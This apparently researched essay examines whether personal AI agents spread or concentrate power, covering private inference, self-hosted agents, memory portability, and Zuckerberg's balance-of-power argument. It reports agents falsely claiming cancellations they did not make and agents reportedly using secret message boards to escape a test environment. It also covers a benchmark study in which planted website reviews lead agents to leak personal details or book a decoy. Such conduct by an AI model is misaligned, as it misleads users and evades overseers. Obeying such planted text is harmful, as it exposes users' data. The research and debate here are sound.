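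The operator also has the machine in its own building. In October 2025, security researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. An operator with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass the phone's check. This would take deliberate fraud, and employees or outsiders might expose it, so private inference still protects Alice much better than a privacy policy does. Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted chip, because the computer calculates with data that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for large models.

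Private inference only stops the operator from reading Alice's data. The operator can still replace the model, raise the price or close her account, and the June order would have shut down a private version of Fable 5 just as quickly. Encrypted web connections similarly limited what network companies could read, but not their other powers. Even with private inference, an airline sees whatever Alice's agent enters when it books a flight.

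### Whether agents make self-hosting easy

AI agents that can do the work of running a server offer a test of whether effort is what stops people from running one. The best-known attempt at a self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. The owner installs it on her computer and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can read her files, run programs and use websites, and it keeps its memory in text files that she can open and edit.

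More than 100,000 people had bookmarked OpenClaw's code on GitHub by early February 2026. That is unusual interest in software that people have to host themselves, and it counts against Marlinspike's claim that people will never want to run their own servers, at least for people with some technical skill. But a bookmark takes one click, so the count does not show how many people run the program or kept running it.

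OpenClaw doesn't include a model. It can use one on the owner's hardware, but early versions of its instructions recommended Anthropic's strongest model. If an owner follows that advice, Anthropic runs the model that interprets her requests and receives whatever parts of her files and the agent's memory each task requires, even though she runs the agent herself.

The company also sets the price. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat monthly plans for OpenClaw and similar programs, so they had to pay by usage or find another model. Their agents became more expensive to run, although nothing on their own computers had changed. But they could leave fairly easily, because the owner of an OpenClaw agent can select another company's model in the settings, and her memory files stay where they are.

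Agents also seem to have made it easier to install a server than to secure one. Within months of OpenClaw's release, security researchers had found tens of thousands of installations that strangers could reach over the Internet. An agent could in principle close such gaps, install updates and restore backups, the chores that put people off running a server.

But to do all that, the agent needs access to everything on the server. Suppose a family moves its photographs from Google to a box at home, then has an agent that runs on Google's Gemini look after the box. Google could see any file the agent opened. A model on the family's own hardware would avoid this, but one that succeeds at 70% of tasks is risky when a wrong command can erase a disk. Until home models become more reliable, an agent can reduce the work of self-hosting mainly by making the family depend on an outside operator again.

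### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent's memory to make it hard for people to switch to another, but in 2026 AI companies made memories easier to move. ChatGPT's users could already download their past conversations. In March, Anthropic and Google each introduced a way to import memories from a competitor. The user copies a prepared request into her old assistant, which lists what it has stored about her, and she pastes the answer into the new one. Google's Gemini can also import a downloaded file of past conversations.

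In earlier systems, an app could use a personal data store only if its developer and the store agreed on a format, and they rarely did. But a language model can read almost any text, so people can move their AI's memory to another company without the two companies first agreeing on a format. Memory is also easier to move than a social network's contacts, because a new agent can use a person's notes even if nobody they know changes agents.

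Switching to a new assistant doesn't transfer everything. The old assistant writes the summary, and Alice can't easily tell what it left out. Her new agent can't use her calendar or bank until she grants permission again. The old company may also hold conclusions it never shows her, such as a guess about her income. According to regulators' guidance, her right under European law to take her data elsewhere does not cover these inferences. Copying her memory to a new company doesn't delete it from the old one.

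The old company can also pass a user's data to someone else. Character.AI, where many users had confided in AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

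The users were about to get an operator they hadn't chosen. Downloading their conversations would give them a copy, but it wouldn't stop the buyer from having one too. They also depend on the company's model, which shapes a companion's manner along with its stored memory. Someone whose agent books flights can probably switch models without minding much, but someone attached to a companion might feel that the new model was a stranger who knew her private thoughts.

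### Whether other services will let the agent in

An agent that its owner controls completely is of little use if shops and banks refuse to deal with it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop on Amazon through its user's account. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, then sued it in November 2025, accusing it of disguising the agent as an ordinary person using Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

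On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that the agent had users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month without deciding whose permission matters. The judge's reasoning resembles the decision against Power Ventures, the startup that tried to combine people's social networks. If that reasoning stands, Amazon will be able to refuse any agent, including one that runs on the user's own computer.

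Small mail servers already have this problem with large providers, and home-built agents may come to have it with shops. A shop that blocked the agents of a company with a billion users would lose many sales, but blocking a few thousand home-built agents would hardly affect it. Shops might therefore accept agents from the largest companies and treat the rest as possible fraud. Kapoor and colleagues add that a platform could design its services to work best with its own agents. Even an owner who can change her model in a day can't replace Amazon if only Amazon sells what she wants.

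### What a website can get an agent to do

A website that lets an agent in can also influence how the agent behaves. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measured this influence with 17 open-weight models. The benchmark first appeared in July 2026, and Liu has since rebuilt it and replaced the original results.

Each model acts for an imaginary user on an imaginary website, with a task such as booking a table or renting an apartment. It starts with the user's instructions, a record of her preferences and twelve personal details, including her passport number and a health condition. The website offers six options. The right choice is the cheapest one that meets her requirements, and a more expensive option with the best rating is a decoy. To succeed, the model has to make the right choice, send only the details the service needs, ask before sharing certain details or spending above a limit, and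 report truthfully what it did.

The models succeeded in between 2% and 82% of episodes. The tasks were possible, because a simple program written for the benchmark succeeded every time with the same information. A program like that would not work on a real website, though.

Liu then changed one thing at a time and compared the results for all the models together.

| What the website added | What the agents did | Without it | With it |
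|---|---|---|---|
| Two "recommended" fields on the form | Sent a detail the service did not need | 2.4% | 58% |
| The same two fields | Sent a sensitive detail, such as a Social Security number | 1.9% | 24% |
| A review asking AI assistants for two personal details | Sent at least one of them | 0.7% | 41% |
| A review telling AI assistants to book the decoy | Booked the decoy | 12% | 33% |
| A "sponsored" label on the decoy | Booked the decoy | 11% | 12% |
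| A countdown and a warning of scarcity | Booked the decoy | 11% | 14% |

The two extra fields were optional, and the agents had instructions to share only what the service needed. Shops' tricks for hurrying people had little effect, perhaps because the user had told the agent exactly how to choose. The planted reviews are more worrying because a stranger can write one. In the earlier systems, someone who sent Alice a message could not normally make her mail program forward her medical records. But an agent reads instructions and information as the same kind of text, so anyone whose text it reads has some chance of changing what it does.

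Even on ordinary pages, in 22% of episodes the agents sent a detail that the user had told them not to send without checking with her. Models that asked more unnecessary questions tended to succeed less often, partly because the smallest models got stuck and repeated themselves. Liu also tried a checklist of the rules and a filter that hid reviews, labels and optional fields from two of the models. The filter almost eliminated needless disclosure for one model, but neither remedy raised overall success by more than nine points.

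In a separate test, the agents had to cancel a subscription while the website offered discounts or a pause. No agent accepted an offer when the user had ruled them out in advance. When the user had said only that she wanted to cancel, four models accepted at least some of the time, and one of them always did. In 184 of the 440 attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent reported that it had cancelled.

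The most successful model, Gemma 4, has 31 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, so the model would fit on Hegghammer's graphics cards. It did much better than a model almost four times its size, which succeeded 53% of the time. For this kind of errand, an owner may be able to run her agent at home without giving up much loyalty, if she chooses the right model.

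Liu did not test any closed models, so the results can't show whether a large company's agent would better resist a manipulative website. The website is also the only adversary in the benchmark. A company that wanted its own agent to favor certain products could train it to do so, without needing to plant a review.

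## If everyone had a loyal AI, would power stay spread out?

Suppose every agent does what its owner wants, no website can trick it, and no company reads, changes or withdraws it. These assumptions set aside Ben Goertzel's objection that whoever runs the agents keeps the power. People could still have very unequal influence, because some agents could do much more for their owners than others.

### The balance-of-power argument

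Mark Zuckerberg thinks that power would stay spread out, and that this would also make AI safe. In his essay for Meta, the argument has four steps:

1. People's values conflict, so a single dominant AI would have to favor some people over others, however benevolent its makers were.
2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
3. These checks fail if only one party has a vastly more capable AI, but they work if everyone has one.
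4. It is therefore safer to give everyone a powerful AI than to try to perfect a single benevolent one.

Zuckerberg's main example is a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win in court even when she was in the wrong, but he argues that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He says the same about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use theirs to repair their own systems.

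The lawyer example compares two extremes, a monopoly and perfect equality. It leaves out the case where everyone has a lawyer but some people have a much better one, or a thousand of them.

### Unequal budgets

Zuckerberg's plan, with a free agent for everyone and an auction for extra computing, falls between those extremes. Suppose a tenant and her landlord go to court with equally strong cases. She uses the free agent, and he buys ten times as much computing for his. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its computing, the landlord would win 91% of the time. If it were proportional to the square root of its computing, he would win 76% of the time. If the free agent could already make the best possible case, he would gain nothing by paying for more.

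The landlord could also use the money to run more agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, compare running many agents to directing a workforce rather than using a better tool. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem at once, though the gains shrink if the agents are very similar. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. They also point out that cheap agents could help people who can't afford experts. A tenant who has no lawyer today might be better off with a basic agent, even if the landlord has a stronger one.

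*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a different auction, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of justice. Every user's agent would start with the same amount of a special currency, and the result would be fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The tenant could then save her currency for the lawsuit and outbid her landlord. In Zuckerberg's auction, people bid with ordinary money, so the landlord could outbid her every time. But somebody would have to issue the special currency and stop poor people from selling theirs for cash.

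One bargaining experiment gives some idea of how much a better agent is worth. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them in an office market. In two of the four runs, each person was randomly assigned an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

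The people with weaker agents did not notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant a balanced deal, they rated theirs 4.06 for fairness, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. This was a small pilot among colleagues, but if the result holds elsewhere, people with weaker agents will have little reason to complain or switch, because they won't know their deals are worse.

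The losses may be smaller in other markets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more. Someone who negotiated $10,000 of purchases a year with a small model on her own device would pay about $200 more, which she might accept in return for not depending on a company.

A stronger model does not always earn more for its owner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers. In one comparison that excluded deals where either side lost money, buyers with GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal, while buyers with the more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-5.2 agreed to more balanced deals, which left more for the supplier. But a model that gives up its owner's profit to make a deal more balanced is not completely loyal, and a company could presumably train a strong model to bargain harder.

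*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities people already face. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

### Copying the best strategy

Unequal influence might be tolerable if it did not become more unequal over time. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) asked a similar question about AI systems that do not share human goals: if they controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled 99%, would people keep 99% of the influence over the long-term future?

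Power would stay spread out if people could use their AIs to copy whatever strategies worked. For example, when an unaligned system finds a good investment, people with an equally capable, loyal AI can make a similar one and keep the returns. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned system could use, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that people would then keep their share. If unaligned systems start with 1% of the resources, the people who hold the rest can be divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group does as well as the unaligned systems, all hundred shares stay equal, and people keep 99%.

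By the same reasoning, owners of personal agents would each keep their share of resources, but the shares would not become equal. A tenant who began with a tenth of her landlord's resources would still have a tenth. Even to keep that tenth, she would need enough money to carry out the strategy she copied. She can buy the same stocks as her landlord, but she can't build a data center, and where returns increase with size, the company that can build one will grow faster.

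Small differences in growth add up. Suppose two parties start at 10 to 1. If both grow by 7% a year, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If the larger party grows by 10% and the smaller by 7%, the ratio after 50 years is

10 × (1.10 / 1.07)^50 ≈ 40

The smaller party then has 29 times what it started with, but its share of the total has fallen from 9% to 2.4%. It is much richer, which helps with tasks like booking flights, but it is weaker than before in a lawsuit or an auction, where the result depends on what the other side can spend.

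The landlord's and the tenant's wealth could grow at different rates even if their agents were identical. Suppose both earn 10% a year on their wealth. The landlord reinvests everything, while the tenant spends 30% of her earnings on rent and her children, so her wealth grows by only 7%. Her agent still served her well, because she wanted to spend that money.

Christiano includes this difference in spending among eleven ways in which the assumption could fail.

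| What could go wrong | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|
| Nobody can make capable AI loyal | The most important danger |
| Each generation's values differ from the last one's | Mostly acceptable, since our own values arose that way |
| Institutions pursue aims of their own, such as short-term targets | A real problem, but institutions are still weaker than people |
| An AI that does not need people alive threatens them with a plague | In an extreme case, people could go into storage and wake later, though this will almost certainly be unnecessary |
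| Someone manipulates the owner instead of attacking her AI | She could avoid contact with others, but may not accept the cost |
| Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | A concern even before AI becomes powerful |
| A small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half | Possibly serious, and the majority cannot copy the threat |
| Reckless groups take risks that careful ones refuse | Probably minor, since causing extinction on purpose is easier than by accident |
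| Groups with simple, explicit goals cooperate better | People can divide the proceeds, vote or hold lotteries |
| Influence over simulated civilizations matters too | Strange, but no obvious reason for copying to fail |
| People spend resources on things other than future influence | A one-time loss, which a majority could recover by taxing savers |

Loyal agents would remove only the first of these problems. They could make manipulation more dangerous, because anyone who changed the owner's mind would also change what her agent did.

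In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that loyalty itself could be a handicap. He argued that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that just pursues its goal, and that she may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the owner could give a broad order, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a narrow one such as starting a car company. The AI would then act on what she would prefer after reflection. This answers the objection about competitiveness but leaves the owner with less control, because the more an agent relies on its own estimate of what she would want, the less her actual instructions matter.

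Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people would probably keep 99% of the resources if they had solved alignment and did not fight among themselves. He was less sure how they would get into that position. Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true, but he thought it was close enough to be a useful starting point.

### An AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI might advance too quickly for others to copy it. If it found a way to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, a system with 1% of the world's computing would have slightly more intelligence than the other 99% combined, and would become the single dominant AI he wants to avoid. He adds that any company that refuses to give its AI substantial computing for self-improvement will fall behind.

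His remedy is for Meta, other AI companies and cloud providers to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. He also hopes several companies will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another.

Suppose these companies devote 10% of their computing to self-improvement and 90% to people's agents. If only the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient, they will have 92% of the effective computing. If the companies immediately give people's agents the same improvement, the agents will keep their 90%. The remedy therefore depends less on how the companies divide their computing than on how quickly they share what they discover. Zuckerberg says that companies should not keep powerful models to themselves. But if even a short lead is as valuable as he thinks, each company has a reason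 to delay sharing.

He accepts that a self-improving AI "is by definition directing and advancing its own goals", so it would not be a loyal agent. He thinks such an AI is safe as long as people's agents remain stronger overall and companies respond to any sign of harmful behavior. By his own figures, though, 1% of the computing could be enough to end the agents' advantage.

### What separate agents cannot settle

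Even if everyone had an equally capable agent, some people would have more bargaining power than others. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and the employer's agent is no better than theirs. Each applicant's agent can improve her chances by accepting slightly lower pay, so the employer benefits from the competition. The applicants would do better if they agreed on a minimum, as union members do.

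Agents could make such agreements much easier. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle pollution disputes privately if bargaining were cheap. If a factory's emissions cost 10,000 residents $50 a year each, no single resident has reason to hire a lawyer, but together they lose $500,000 a year. Krier expects their agents to form a "digital union" almost instantly and name a single price.

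Krier also imagines a club for homeowners negotiating with a developer. Each would privately enter the lowest payment she would accept, and software would turn these into one offer at a common price. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, but that seems wrong for the homeowner with the highest minimum, since everyone's price may have to rise to meet hers. His remedy for habitual exaggerators is to tax them on the value they claim.

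Krier accepts that agents cannot decide whether people start with a right to clean air or a factory starts with a right to pollute. A poor farmer might also sell his rights cheaply because he needs the cash. Krier leaves the starting rights to democratic politics. He wants the state to enforce agreements and to provide baseline agents for people who cannot pay, much as it provides public defenders. Zuckerberg's lawyer example also relies on the state, because two equally good lawyers produce a fair result only if both sides must obey a judge.

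Agents that serve different people can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having everyone share one. In one test, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. One shared agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. In larger groups, many agents never did anything.

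However, the users could do better without giving up their own agents. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank the jobs by value, groups of four and eight outperformed the single shared agent, even when the lead could only give advice. In another test, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic. Giving the agents a few shared instructions raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent serving all the patients. Somebody still has to write the instructions or choose the lead, and people with conflicting interests may disagree about who that should be.

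Giving everyone an agent can also fail to produce varied decisions if the agents are copies of the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents' choices were therefore bad for their own users as well as for the group.

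Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a media researcher, objects more broadly in Tech Policy Press that problems such as climate change and pandemics require people to decide together, and that giving each person a better assistant will not solve them. Krier's agents might help people reach a decision, but a majority would still need some way to make those who disagreed follow it.

### Whether anyone can control the agents

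All of this assumes that the agents are loyal, which the journalist Casey Newton thinks Zuckerberg takes too much for granted. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he argues that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. His evidence includes OpenAI agents that used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

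Zuckerberg's argument that people will not use agents they distrust does not answer this, because OpenAI was running those agents internally and customers had no chance to reject them. If people cannot reliably control such agents, giving everyone one would multiply the problem without balancing power among their owners. Concentration would not solve it either, since these agents escaped a single company's control. Newton's evidence supports caution before release more than it supports leaving AI in a few hands.

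### Danger as a reason for central control

Even perfectly loyal agents could lead to centralization, because some owners would use them to do harm. Suppose a million people could each use their agent to make a dangerous pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is about 63%. Everyone else would have equally good agents, but that balance of power would not help people who were already infected. Voters who feared this would probably demand that the government restrict who may have such an agent.

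Governments have already begun to act on such fears, as the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing than attackers, and sometimes better models. He wants AI companies to give the government versions of their models before training is complete, so it can repair important systems. He also points out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open models to fix its software after a security incident. This answer is reasonable for software because a defender can send a repair to millions of computers in a day.

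This argument is weaker for biology, because people cannot all be vaccinated overnight. Zuckerberg says there is little precedent for judging the biological risk, and that society should adjust if harmful examples appear. Newton objects that adjusting afterward is not a plan for irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Krier, who otherwise favors private bargaining, agrees that nobody can bargain over a "recipe for ruin" and that the state must prevent one.

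Giving defenders more computing also changes the balance that Zuckerberg wants to protect. If the government has the most computing and the earliest models, people's agents cannot match it, so people would have to rely on courts and elections to check its power. Yet Zuckerberg himself lists government tyranny among the risks of AI.

In Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak warns against accepting central control too readily. He writes that there were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, but that in hindsight the response was not worth the loss of freedom. He supports safeguards but wants evidence about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

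The amount of central control also depends on what the government restricts. Zuckerberg suggests limiting the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge. A regulator could then inspect the companies that sell those materials without deciding what everyone's agent may do. But if someone could make a pathogen from ordinary supplies, inspecting sellers would not be enough, and it would be much harder to resist pressure to control the agents themselves.
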